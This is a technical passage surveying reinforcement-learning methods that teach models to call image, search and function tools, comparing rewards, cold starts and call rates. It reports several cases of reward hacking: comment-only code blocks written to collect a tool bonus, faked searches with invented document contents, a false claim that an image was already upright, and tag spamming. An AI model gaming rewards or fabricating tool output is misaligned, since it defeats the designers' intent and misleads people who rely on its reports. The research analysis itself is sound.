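Hong and colleagues next added the tool bonus from DeepEyes. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, write out the reward that DeepEyes optimises for a rollout $\tau$:

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{answer}}(\tau) + R_{\text{format}}(\tau) + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{answer}}(\tau) > 0.5]\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{calls}(\tau) > 0]$$

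The last term, the bonus, equals 1 if the answer is right and the rollout contains at least one tool call, and 0 otherwise.

The bonus greatly changes the advantages within a GRPO group. Suppose three of eight rollouts are right without a tool, one is right with a tool, four are wrong, and all have the correct format. Without the bonus, all four correct rollouts have an advantage of +1. With it, the correct rollout that used the tool has an advantage of about +1.98, the other correct ones have +0.54, and the wrong ones have −0.90. However, the bonus can't help until the model samples a correct answer that includes a tool call.

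The tool-initiation equation extends easily to this case, although none of these papers does so. Let $b$ be the size of the bonus when a correct answer is worth 1, and leave out the format reward. Rollouts with a tool then earn $(1+b)C$ on average and rollouts without one earn $D$, so

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)\big[(1+b)C - D\big]$$

With $b = 1$, tool use grows whenever rollouts with a tool are more than half as accurate as those without. The model in the pilot probably met that condition, since it scored 63.9% with tools and 78.5% without them on V*.

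At first the bonus worked, and the model wrote correct, runnable code. With more training it converged on exactly one code block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. This is reward hacking, because the model collected the reward without doing what the designers intended.

The same arithmetic explains the comment-only blocks. A block of comments can't crash and doesn't change what the model sees, so rollouts with one should be about as accurate as those with no tool call, and they also collect the bonus. They earn $(1+b)D$, while rollouts with real code earn $(1+b)C$. Because the bonus multiplies both, real code earns more only if $C > D$, the same condition as before Hong and colleagues added the bonus. One call earns the same bonus as several, so a second block would not have raised the reward.

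Requiring a correct answer therefore withholds the bonus when the model is wrong, but it doesn't make the call contribute to the answer. Dong and colleagues saw similar behaviour with the same bonus and a set of simple image tools. Their model made more tool calls, but it often wrote its answer before using the tools.

### The cold start that followed

Hong and colleagues responded with a cold start, choosing its questions by testing Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model attempted each question eight times without tools, and they kept only questions it answered correctly at most twice. It then attempted each remaining question eight times with tools. Those it could solve went into the RL set, and the rest went into the cold-start set.

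Three stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the demonstrations. Whenever one of them called a tool, the system ran the call and returned the real output before the model continued. Hong and colleagues kept only demonstrations that ended in a correct answer and contained no code errors. They also added long text-only reasoning without tool calls.

Fine-tuning on this data raised accuracy with tools to at least the original model's accuracy without them, as the table above shows, so tool use was no longer a handicap when RL began. The RL reward covered only accuracy and format, with no bonus for tool use, and accuracy rose further on every benchmark.

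Perception demonstrations helped on perception benchmarks but not on reasoning. Reasoning demonstrations alone helped little or even made results worse. Adding the text-only reasoning improved tool use on complex tasks, so this cold start helped partly by improving reasoning rather than by giving practice with tools.

The RL stage also needed varied questions. The cold-started model scored 56.8% on MMSearch, a benchmark that requires web search. After RL on perception questions, reasoning questions or both, it scored between 52.6% and 55.0%. When RL included search questions, it scored 63.7%. RL therefore weakened a tool skill the model had learned from the demonstrations when the RL questions didn't require that skill.

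It is less clear how much of the recovery came from the demonstrations. The RL questions were ones the model rarely solved without tools but could sometimes solve with them. Selecting such questions favours tool use even without a cold start, because it keeps $D$ low and ensures that some calls succeed. Separating the two effects would require RL on the selected questions without the cold start, and Hong and colleagues don't report such a run.

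Tool use also fell during the successful RL run. The cold-started model used tools on most questions, and RL reduced that share significantly, while the average number of calls declined steadily. Hong and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to call tools only when they help. The evidence mostly supports this interpretation, since accuracy rose and the number of calls still varied widely between rollouts. In the pilot, by contrast, every rollout ended up with one empty block. The steady decline leaves it unclear where the average would settle in a longer run.

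### ReVPT and VepAgent report the same decline

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools*. Their system, ReVPT, gives Qwen2.5-VL models of 3 and 7 billion parameters four tools, which detect objects, zoom in, trace edges and estimate depth. When the team first tried the DeepSeek-R1-Zero method, the model's tendency to use tools declined progressively. The main text reports this in one sentence without call rates, so readers can't tell how high the rate started or whether it reached zero. This makes it weaker evidence than the DeepEyesV2 pilot.

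Zhou and colleagues suggest two likely reasons: the tasks didn't inherently require tools, and the processed images, such as coloured depth maps, differed from what the model had seen in its original training. Either would reduce tool use in the tool-initiation equation, because a model that can answer without tools has a high $D$ and a model that can't interpret the tool's output has a low $C$.

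Their main results support the first reason, at least for the larger model. After a cold start on about 1,500 demonstrations written by GPT-4.1, they trained both model sizes with RL. They also trained comparison models with RL on text alone, without tools.

| Model | CV-Bench, RL without tools | CV-Bench, cold start and RL with tools | Average of eight benchmarks, without tools | Average of eight benchmarks, with tools |
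|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 72.9% | 81.2% | 60.6% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 83.3% | 84.2% | 69.4% | 69.4% |

On CV-Bench, which tests counting, spatial relations, depth and distance, tools raised the 3B model's score by about eight points and the 7B model's by one point. Across all eight benchmarks, they made no difference at 7B. A 7B model that stops calling these tools during zero-RL may therefore lose little. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such tools help less as models grow from small to moderate size, but they expect tools to become useful again for the most advanced models, which can write their own.

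There is also some support for the second reason. In one failure, the depth tool returned a correct map that the model ignored. In another, the object detector labelled a mattress as a pillow, and the model gave a wrong answer to a question it could have answered correctly without the tool. The second example shows that the tool's own errors can also lower $C$. Practice in calling the detector would not correct its labels, although the model could learn to check them.

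The ReVPT demonstrations included a short hint, one or two sentences of reasoning about whether visual tools suited the question. After fine-tuning, the 7B model scored 80.2% on CV-Bench with the hint and 77.8% without it. As in DeepEyesV2, the model called tools less often after RL than after the cold start, with the largest drops for object detection and edge detection. Zhou and colleagues had also tried a larger set of tools, including rotation and highlighting, but the model rarely used them.

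A year later, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) reported the same decline in *VepAgent*, in very similar terms. Their system, which is given part of a video and predicts what will happen next, starts from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a newer model than the others used. When they first tried RL directly, tool calls became progressively less frequent. The main text again has one sentence on this and no call rates. Their explanation resembles Zhou and colleagues' second reason, a mismatch between images processed by tools and the model's pretraining data.

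That explanation fits only two of VepAgent's four tools, the one that retrieves extra video frames and the one that magnifies part of a frame. The other two return text, one summarising the sequence of events so far and the other describing fine details. Unfamiliar images can't explain why a model would stop calling a tool that returns ordinary sentences. Chen and colleagues don't break the decline down by tool, so the model may have mostly dropped the image tools.

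The tools were useful once the model had learned to use them. On FutureBench, a test of event prediction, the model scored 59.1% before training, 71.6% after supervised fine-tuning, 75.1% after fine-tuning and RL without tools, and 78.8% after fine-tuning and RL with tools. Removing the event summariser lowered the score by 3.1 points, the largest drop for any tool, and removing the magnifier lowered it by only 0.5. A decline in tool use would therefore have hurt this model more than it hurt ReVPT's 7B model.

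Chen and colleagues attribute the step-by-step gains to the difficulty of RL without prior fine-tuning. Their comparison doesn't test this, because no run skips fine-tuning. The case for a cold start in VepAgent therefore rests on the one-sentence report of the failed attempt.

### Crop-and-zoom without demonstrations

DeepEyes had already succeeded without demonstrations, starting from the same 7B model as DeepEyesV2. Its only tool enlarges a chosen region of the image, and its reward included the conditional bonus. In the comparison by Hong and colleagues, DeepEyes scored 85.6% on V*, against 78.5% for the original model and 81.8% for DeepEyesV2. DeepEyesV2 scored higher on most other benchmarks, including MathVerse (52.7% against 47.3%) and HR-Bench, another test of perception in high-resolution images (77.9% against 75.1% at 4K and 73.8% against 72.6% at 8K).

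The type of tool probably explains much of the difference between DeepEyes and the failed pilot. To crop an image by function call, the model only has to give the four coordinates of a box, and even an imprecise box returns a picture, often a useful one. In the pilot, the model had to write a working program to crop an image, and one mistake could leave it with an error message. Early in training, calls to the crop tool are therefore more likely to lead to a correct answer. Empty calls are also harder to make with the crop tool, although the model can still crop a useless region.

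Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, removed the bonus and used GRPO to train two models with a crop-and-zoom tool, rewarding only correct answers. Qwen3-VL-8B had already been explicitly trained with this tool, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B had not. About 80% of the roughly 15,000 training examples were high-resolution questions, chosen to encourage tool use.

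Each model was tested before RL under three conditions, with scores averaged over six benchmarks. In the middle condition, the prompt described the tool but the model wasn't allowed to run it.

| Model before RL | No tool in prompt | Tool in prompt, calls forbidden | Tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4% | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0% | 40.0% | 61.2% |

Qwen2.5-VL scored 6.2 points lower with the tool than without it, but nearly all of that loss appeared as soon as the prompt described the tool, even when the model couldn't use it. RL compares rollouts that share a prompt, so the more relevant comparison is between the last two columns, which differ by only 0.4 points. Forbidding calls isn't quite the same as the model choosing not to call, but the result suggests that this reward gave RL little reason to discourage cropping at the start. For Qwen3-VL, being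 able to use the tool added 21 points, which is a strong reason to keep calling it.

To track what RL changed, Ma and colleagues tested 21 checkpoints with and without the tool and sorted the differences into gains and harms. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. With the tool available, it might correct seven of its 50 wrong answers, five by calling the tool and two without calling it. It might also lose 13 of its 50 correct answers, eight after a call and five without one. The net change of $5 + 2 - 8 - 5 = -6$ points doesn't show these gains and losses separately.

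For Qwen2.5-VL, gains from tool calls rose early in training, turning an initial deficit into an advantage, then levelled off and declined slightly, while harms from tool calls kept falling. For Qwen3-VL, the gains declined from the start, mainly because the model improved without the tool and so needed it less. The DeepEyesV2 pilot stopped calling tools early in training, but neither of these runs did, even though they had no demonstrations or bonus.

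Most of the improvement, however, had little to do with the tool. Accuracy without the tool rose from 48.4% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.0% to 68.1% for Qwen3-VL. When Ma and colleagues trained the same models with no tool at all, final scores were almost the same, at 64.4% and 67.8%. By their measure, changes in the tool's effect made up 30% of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. They conclude that the models learned to "safely coexist" with the tool instead of mastering it.

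After this kind of training, the model still often failed to call the tool when it should have. On three of the benchmarks, the researchers looked at questions that Qwen2.5-VL had failed without the tool both before and after RL. With the tool available, it still failed 370 of these, and in 271 of them it made no call. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. They also examined the 99 failures that did include a call. The model cropped the wrong region in 52 and misread a suitable crop in 37. In the other 10, it found the right region, but the target was still too hard to see.

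This fits the sampling problem described earlier, because calls on very hard questions rarely succeed. Ma and colleagues tried a reward bonus, but it mainly changed how often the models called the tool and did not produce lasting improvement on the hard questions. These reward changes affected calling behaviour especially in Qwen2.5-VL, perhaps because Qwen3-VL already had an established way of using the tool.

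Experience with cropping may not keep a model calling other tools. Chen and colleagues gave a smaller model from the same Qwen3-VL series a set of tools that included a magnifier, and saw its tool use decline.

### ToolsRL: rewarding the call before the answer

Dong and colleagues designed ToolsRL to teach tool use without demonstrations or a bonus for calling tools. The tools zoom, rotate, or flip an image, or draw lines or points on it. They train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GRPO in two stages of 200 steps each. In the first stage, the reward depends on how well the model uses its tools. In the second, it depends on the final answer and its format. The model may still call tools in the second stage, but doing so adds no reward.

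A first-stage question might name an object in a photograph and ask the model to find it. The model zooms in, possibly several times, and reports which of the resulting pictures shows the object. A program then compares the model's boxes with a box that annotators had already drawn around the object. It counts the pixels in both boxes ($TP$), those only in the model's box ($FP$) and those only in the correct box ($FN$), and computes

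$$\text{ModF1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 0.1\,FP + FN}$$

The factor of 0.1 reduces the penalty for crops larger than the object. If the object fills a 100 by 100 pixel square and the model crops a 300 by 300 pixel square around it, $TP$ is 10,000, $FP$ is 80,000 and $FN$ is zero. The score is 0.71, but it would be 0.20 if extra pixels counted in full. With the full penalty, the final model averaged 2.13 calls on VisualProbe, a visual search benchmark, and scored 42.9%. With the factor of 0.1, it averaged 3.20 calls and scored 46.3%.

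Partial credit helped with drawing too. When a point or line had to fall within 10 pixels of the target to earn any reward, the model almost never discovered how to draw usefully, and it marked points only 0.23 times per sample. When the reward fell gradually with distance, it marked points 0.64 times per sample. Early in training, the model rarely draws a precise line by chance, but it often draws one closer to the target than another attempt, and GRPO can learn from rollouts as long as their rewards differ.

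For each question, half of the tool reward comes from the best call in the rollout and half from the call that the model reports as useful. Dong and colleagues tested each half separately. Rewarding only the best call led to very many redundant calls, because bad calls did not lower the reward. Rewarding only the reported call led the model to make few calls and explore little.

The first stage also had a loophole. When some training documents were already upright, the model often reported that the original image was correct without rotating anything. Training only on rotated or flipped documents closed the loophole. Accuracy on rotated documents rose from 67.1% to 79.4% while average calls fell from 6.98 to 4.26, so more calls didn't mean better tool use.

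In the second stage, the model kept making about three to five calls per sample. A model trained with the answer reward alone stayed near one call, and adding the conditional bonus raised that only modestly. The three runs shared the same data, prompts and answer reward, so the first stage probably caused the difference. That stage also gave ToolsRL 200 more steps of training, which could account for some of its higher accuracy.

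| Training | Rotated documents | Rotated infographics | Low-resolution infographics | VisualProbe | TableVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 53.8 | 50.9 | 28.4 | 66.2 |
| Answer reward only | 62.6 | 60.0 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 70.6 |
| Answer reward and conditional bonus | 71.1 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 68.3 |
| Answer and tool-accuracy rewards together | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 70.5 |
| ToolsRL, two stages | 77.3 | 61.4 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 70.2 |

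ToolsRL gained most on rotated documents, where it beat the answer reward alone by almost 15 points. It gained nothing on tables, which a model can usually read without altering the image. This fits Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that a model stops using tools when the task doesn't require them. Rotated infographics are an exception. They should need the rotation tool just as much, but ToolsRL gained only 1.4 points on them. The training set contained rotated documents but no infographics, so some of the skill may not have carried over to them.

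The order of the rewards also mattered. When Dong and colleagues used the tool-accuracy and answer rewards together from the start, the model often fell back on reasoning in text and scored lower on rotated documents than with the answer reward alone. With separate stages, the model could learn to use its tools well before it was rewarded for correct answers. A cold start also teaches tool use first, but with demonstrations. ToolsRL needs only the location of an object or the angle of a rotation, much of which a program can generate, but it works only for tools whose correct use a program can check.

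Demonstrations don't guarantee frequent calls either. Dong and colleagues compared several systems by their average number of calls per sample during training. DeepEyes, which had no demonstrations, averaged 1.0. Of four systems that began with a cold start, Mini-o3 averaged 5.5, but Pixel Reasoner averaged 0.8, OpenThinkIMG 0.7 and ReVPT 0.6. These systems differ in their tools and tasks, so the averages are only roughly comparable.

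## Search agents: instructions and examples placed in the prompt

Calling a search engine is easier than writing a program, because the model only has to put a few words between two markers and almost any query returns something readable. Search should therefore be the task where a prompt is most likely to replace fine-tuning on demonstrations. A prompt was mostly enough for Qwen models. Researchers described the search engine in a few sentences and rewarded correct answers, and the models searched more as training went on. The same approach worked badly with a reasoning model, and a Llama model stopped searching altogether unless it was first rewarded for searching.

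### Search-R1: a template that permits searching

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions with a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The same short template precedes every question and describes four pairs of tags:

- **Reasoning:** the model must reason between these tags first, and again each time it gets new information.
- **Search:** if the model finds that it lacks some knowledge, it can write a query here, as often as it wants.
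- **Information:** the system inserts the top three passages here.
- **Answer:** once the model needs no more outside knowledge, it writes a short answer here.

The template therefore requires reasoning but makes searching optional, whereas ToRL's prompt contained an explicit instruction to write programs. Jin and colleagues deliberately avoided encouraging searches so that they could observe the effect of RL alone. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer.

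If the model stops without writing a search or an answer, the system inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model continues, up to a limit of four actions. A model that gets the format wrong can therefore try again within the same rollout.

One test question asks where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model trained with RL but no search engine guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The Search-R1 model looked up the perfume, found Britney Spears, and looked up her birthplace. It then ran a third search that it didn't need and answered McComb, Mississippi.

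In the run that started from the 7B base model, responses became much shorter over the first 100 steps as the model dropped filler words, and the reward rose slightly. After that, the model searched more often and the reward rose substantially, even though training used no demonstrations and no bonus for tool use. Jin and colleagues plot the number of valid searches per response, which grows over training, but they don't state the values.

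Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 18.1% of questions from memory, averaged over seven question sets. Retrieved text already helped at this stage, raising the score to 30.4% when the system looked up each question and put the passages in the prompt. Prompting alone captured little of that benefit, since the same model scored only 20.6% when it had to search for itself under Search-o1, a prompting method. RL with search brought the 7B base model to 43.1%, compared with 27.6% for RL without search.

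### Base and instruction-tuned starts

Jin and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models began with a higher reward and improved faster, but base models ended with a similar training reward. The same group's follow-up, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), added a format reward $\lambda$ for using the tags properly. A correct answer in the correct format earns 1, a correct answer in the wrong format $1-\lambda$, a wrong answer in the correct format $\lambda$, and anything else 0. $\lambda$ was 0.4 for the 7B models and 0.2 for the others. The table gives average accuracy over the seven question sets.

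| Starting model | PPO, answer reward only | PPO, with format reward | GRPO, answer reward only | GRPO, with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3% | 38.9% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 32.5% | 33.4% | 33.6% | 31.9% |
| 7B base | 43.1% | 43.4% | 35.0% | 42.0% |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 38.5% | 37.0% | 39.6% | 37.8% |
| 14B base | 47.9% | 45.9% | 46.2% | 49.1% |
| 14B instruction-tuned | 43.3% | 45.6% | 44.6% | 47.1% |

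With the answer reward alone, the base and instruction-tuned models each score higher in three of the six comparisons. With the format reward, the base model scores higher in all six, though by only 0.3 points in one. Instruction tuning helped the models follow the template early on, but it didn't lead to a better search agent. These are single scores without error ranges, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

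The 3B base model gained most from the format reward, especially on Bamboogle, whose questions usually need two facts looked up in turn. With PPO, its score there rose from 8.8% with only the answer reward to 32.3% with the format reward added. RL without a search engine reached 22.4%, so the search agent trained only on the answer reward did worse than a model that couldn't search. Perhaps it had learned to search once and answer straight away, but the paper gives no search counts for this run. The template allowed repeated searches throughout, but this was evidently not enough for a small base model.

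### Changing only the template, the model or the search engine

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, reproduced Search-R1 and changed only the template. The new template drops the requirement to reason between tags and instructs the model to directly use what it finds. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 42.2% at 7B and from 28.9% to 29.7% at 3B. These gains are small, and the 7B gain is about as large as the gaps between the 7B reproduction and the original paper's scores of 43.1% for the base model and 38.5% for the instruction-tuned model.

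Under the original template, which required reasoning tags to help the model think, one 7B run collapsed as the model produced more and more of them. In the ten steps before the collapse, the correlation between the number of tags and reward was 0.43, compared with about zero in a stable run. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model came to treat the tags themselves as a source of reward.

Both templates offer the search engine in nearly the same words, so comparing them can't show whether a stronger request for searches would help. The template does little to determine the number of searches, which varied with the training algorithm even when the template stayed the same. With the new template and the 7B model, PPO ended at 1.97 searches per question, GRPO at 1.44, and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, at 1.35. Accuracy was between 42.2% and 43.7% for all three.

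The starting model mattered far more. In the follow-up study, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, in the same way. With PPO, the base model scored 43.4% and the reasoning model 34.4%; with GRPO, they scored 42.0% and 10.0%. The reasoning model rarely searched early in training, so it seldom received a reward for searching. It slowly learned to search with PPO, but the GRPO run collapsed.

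Jin and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning model's weaker ability to follow instructions. That is plausible, because a template can only raise the call rate of a model that follows it. But the two models differ in many other ways, and a habit of reasoning at length from memory could also have made the reasoning model search less. It had been fine-tuned on a great many demonstrations, but none of them helped it search.

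The follow-up study also varied the search engine while keeping the template and the 7B base model fixed. When the engine returned random passages, the model quickly stopped searching and finished at 24.1%. With BM25, which matches keywords, it searched more and more to make up for poor results and reached 35.2%. With E5, which matches passages by meaning, it made a moderate number of searches and reached 43.0%. The random engine is a clean test of the tool-initiation equation because random passages can't make an answer more accurate. RL removed the searches even though the prompt still invited the model to search at every step.

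### R1-Searcher: rewarding the search before the answer

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also describes the search engine in the prompt, but doesn't rely on the prompt to establish the habit of searching. It trains Qwen2.5-7B base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages.

The first stage uses 350 questions. A rollout gets 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct format, whether or not the answer is right. The second stage uses 8,148 questions and gives no reward for searching. Its reward is the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 2 subtracted for incorrect format.

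The tool-initiation equation extends to the first stage. Let $F_s$ be the share of searching rollouts with correct format and $F_n$ the share of the others. Searching rollouts earn $0.5 + 0.5F_s$ on average and the others $0.5F_n$, so

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + F_s - F_n)$$

The last factor can't be negative. Even if every rollout that searched broke the format and every other rollout followed it, searching would earn as much reward as not searching. The first stage therefore raises the call rate however poor the searches are, as long as the model searches occasionally at the start, which the prompt has to ensure. In the second stage, searching is again favored only if it leads to better answers, but by then searches are common.

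Song and colleagues report that when they skipped the first stage with Llama, the model answered directly without retrieving anything. They give this one sentence in a list of training problems, without call rates or a final score, and don't mention a similar run with Qwen. Still, the prompt clearly failed to keep the tool in use. Retrieved passages could help this model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two facts, the untrained Llama scored 20.8% from memory and 33.4% with passages that the system had retrieved for it.

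After both stages, Llama's answers on HotpotQA contained the reference answer 64.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for Qwen's. A short period of rewarding searches thus brought Llama roughly level with Qwen. The format rules had to be strict because the models found ways around them, such as faking a search by writing the document tags without a query and inventing the contents.

The choice of questions probably also helped. Song and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempt each candidate question with search, and the second stage uses only those that took it ten or more attempts, so few of them can be easy to answer from memory. When the team replaced the hardest questions, which had taken more than 20 attempts, the trained model searched less and its average score fell from 60.8% to 58.8%.

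Song and colleagues also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on 4,768 successful rollouts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, most of which included a search. RL scored about ten points higher from both starting models. The fine-tuned models wrote queries, but at worse times and with less relevant wording, and they relied on incorrect memories. No run combined the two methods, so the result is not evidence against a cold start followed by RL. The method's successor, *R1-Searcher++* (2025), added a cold start that fine-tunes the model on correct, properly formatted sampled responses, without using a stronger model to write them. These demonstrations teach format and habit more than any new skill.

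### Worked examples that leave the prompt

Instructions tell the model what a search looks like, and a worked example shows one. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, put such examples in the training prompt and then take them away, with no fine-tuning on demonstrations. They call the method ICRL. GPT-5.2 wrote three examples, each a question followed by reasoning, a search, the returned text, more reasoning and an answer. Training with GRPO then runs in three stages:

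1. All three examples precede every training question.
2. Once the model has made enough progress, the prompt keeps only two.
3. The last two go at the same time, and the model trains with the written instructions alone.

*SKILL0* (2026) similarly withdraws written skill descriptions during RL. It argues that when a model follows such descriptions, "competence resides in the context, not in the model", so RL has to move that competence into the weights.

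Let $I_k$ be the tool-initiation rate with $k$ examples in the prompt, and suppose that before training $I_3$ is 90% and $I_0$ is 5%. Training with three examples changes $I_3$ directly, because the rollouts follow those examples. It changes $I_0$ only to the extent that the habit carries over to a prompt the model hasn't practised with. If $I_0$ has reached 60% when the last example is removed, GRPO has plenty of calls to learn from. If it is still 5%, the run has the same shortage of calls that zero-RL would have had at the beginning. A cold start avoids this switch to a prompt without examples, because fine-tuning changes the weights before RL begins.

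In Ye and colleagues' 7B run, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model kept calling tools after the examples were removed from the prompt. Its responses became shorter when the last examples were removed and then grew again, the reward stayed fairly steady, and the number of valid tool calls rose during the final stage. They plot the number of calls without stating values, and the share of rollouts that contained a call can't be worked out from that number.

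They credit the rise to the model internalising tool use, but their reward also rewards searching directly. Correctness makes up 80% of the reward and format 20%, and a response without a search loses a tenth of the format part, or 0.02 in total. GRPO's normalisation can magnify this small difference. If all eight rollouts for a question are wrong but correctly formatted, and only one includes a search, that one earns 0.20 and the others 0.18. Its advantage is then +2.65, as much as a lone correct answer would get. Whether the answers are all right or all wrong, if the rollouts differ only in searching, the penalty alone determines the update and favours searching. The examples may have established the habit of searching, but this penalty would have helped to preserve it after the examples were removed.

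The paper also lacks the most useful comparison, a run with the same model and reward but no examples in the prompt at any point in training. Without its examples, ICRL's prompt is almost the same as Search-R1's template, and instruction-tuned Qwen models trained with that template learned to search without examples.

Ye and colleagues instead compare their results with published systems. At 7B, ICRL averaged 49.1% on five question sets, against 38.2% for Search-R1. The Search-R1 scores are identical to those Jin and colleagues published for the model they trained from an instruction-tuned start, which searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Ye and colleagues describe the search tool as live Google results in one passage and as a BM25 retriever in another. If they used Google, the search engine could explain much of the gap. In the follow-up study by Jin and colleagues, a 7B base model trained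 on Wikipedia searches went from 42.4% to 56.0% on Bamboogle when it was given Google instead at test time. ICRL's 7B model scored 48.0% on Bamboogle.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL has similar weaknesses. O²-Searcher, a 3B search agent with a cold start, averaged 37.3%, and ICRL at the same size averaged 40.2%. According to the text, ICRL wins on four of the five sets, but its scores are higher on only three. Nearly all of its lead comes from TriviaQA, where it is 12.9 points ahead. On the other four sets, ICRL averages 32.1% and O²-Searcher 31.7%.

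In mathematics with a code interpreter, ICRL scored 64.1% on AIME24 and 51.7% on AIME25 starting from Qwen3-8B, compared with 67.0% and 49.3% for the cold-started ReTool. The ICRL paper lists both under Qwen3-8B, but ReTool's scores are the same as those in SimpleTIR's comparison of 32B models, so they very probably belong to an older and larger model. The results show that ICRL can train capable agents from three demonstrations instead of thousands, but the comparison doesn't measure what a cold start would have added to the same model.

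When Ye and colleagues added a single-example stage to the schedule before removing examples entirely, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 20.8% on TriviaQA and from 53.6% to 26.8% on 2Wiki, another set of two-step questions. More than 80% of questions now ended within two searches. They conclude that cutting examples too early encourages the model to stop too soon, but this doesn't fit the results well, because the schedule that failed was the more gradual of the two. The score of 20.8% is also about half of what the untrained model achieved on TriviaQA from memory, so something worse than early stopping probably went wrong. GRPO runs in Search-R1 sometimes collapsed late in training, and a longer schedule gives a run more time to collapse. Repeated runs of both schedules could show whether the extra stage caused the drop.

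### A controlled test of temporary examples

Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, ran the comparison missing from ICRL, though on puzzles and programming instead of tool use. They trained the same models with and without temporary examples. At step $t$ of $T$, each training question receives two worked examples with probability

$$p_t = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{t-1}{T-1}\right)$$

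The probability of including examples in the prompt falls steadily from one half to zero. The model therefore practises without examples at least half of the time from the first step, whereas in ICRL it practises without them only in the last stage. Agashe and colleagues chose this mixture to prevent the model from depending on the examples.

With GRPO, the examples improved the final score on all five puzzle types for both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by between 1.3 and 22.3 points. The largest gain was for Qwen on sorting words alphabetically, from 53.3% to 75.7%. The reward stayed higher after the examples were removed.

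Without any training, examples in the prompt had raised Qwen's accuracy on that task only from 1.3% to 8.7%. In a group of eight rollouts, however, that increase raises the chance of at least one success from 10% to 52%. A prompt can therefore help GRPO even if the model still fails most of the time, as long as successes become common enough to learn from.

The examples didn't help on every task. When Agashe and colleagues replaced GRPO with RLOO, a related algorithm, three puzzle types improved by 26 to 47 points, but accuracy on a task that involved transforming grids of numbers fell from 8.7% to 1.7%. They suggest that examples must suit the structure of the task. Starting with examples on more than half of the questions also lowered the final score on the puzzle where they tested this.

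### Skills that a prompt can't supply

The programming test in the same paper comes closest to testing a skill the model lacked. It uses Q, a terse language for financial databases that few models have seen much of. Two examples in the prompt raised the share of solved problems from 0% to only 0.4%, so they didn't teach the model to program in Q. Plain GRPO reached 5.0%, and GRPO with temporary examples reached 26.3%. The starting model had already been pretrained on Q text, so the examples and the reward drew on knowledge that it had but rarely used successfully.

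Search-R1 and ICRL similarly rely on models that could already write a sensible query and read a paragraph. The models only had to learn when to search and which tags to use. Most of their questions need one to three searches. Browsing the open web for an obscure fact can take many more, and each step can fail. If a task needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds in 0.6% of attempts, and a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 5% of the time. A prompt that makes the model search in every rollout does not change those odds.

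*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, reports that practice roughly follows this pattern. About half of the systems in its tables skip the cold start, as did *ReSearch* (2025), which trained a search agent with GRPO and no supervised reasoning. Developers who use a cold start report steadier early training and faster learning of the format. The survey highlights WebSailor, a system for complex web tasks. Its developers compared direct RL with RL after a modest cold start, and the cold-started model performed much better by the end of training. They called the cold start indispensable because early rewards were rare.

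## Function calling: rewards that grade the call, and calls whose syntax breaks

In mathematics, image and search tasks, a model can often reach the right answer without a tool, so rewarding correct answers may teach it to stop calling tools. This is less likely in function calling, where a developer gives the model a list of functions and their parameters, and the correct response to many requests is a particular call. A program can compare the model's call with a reference, so a model that never calls a function gets little reward. Zero-RL has worked well with such rewards. Valid calls can still disappear if the model keeps trying to call functions but no longer gets the syntax right.

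### ToolRL: partial credit for a partly correct call

Qian and colleagues add two scores to form ToolRL's reward. The format score is 1 if the response contains all the required fields in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness score runs from −3 to 3 and depends on how closely the model's calls match the reference calls:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\,\frac{S}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

Here $S$ is the number of match points and $S_{\max}$ is the highest number possible. Choosing the right tools earns up to one point. For each reference call, matching parameter names earn up to one point, and each correct parameter value earns one point.

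Suppose a user wants to know what 200 euros are worth in dollars. The reference is one call to a currency converter with three parameters (amount, source currency and target currency), so the maximum is five points.

| Response | Match points | Correctness | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| One wrong value | 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| One misnamed parameter | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
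| No call | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

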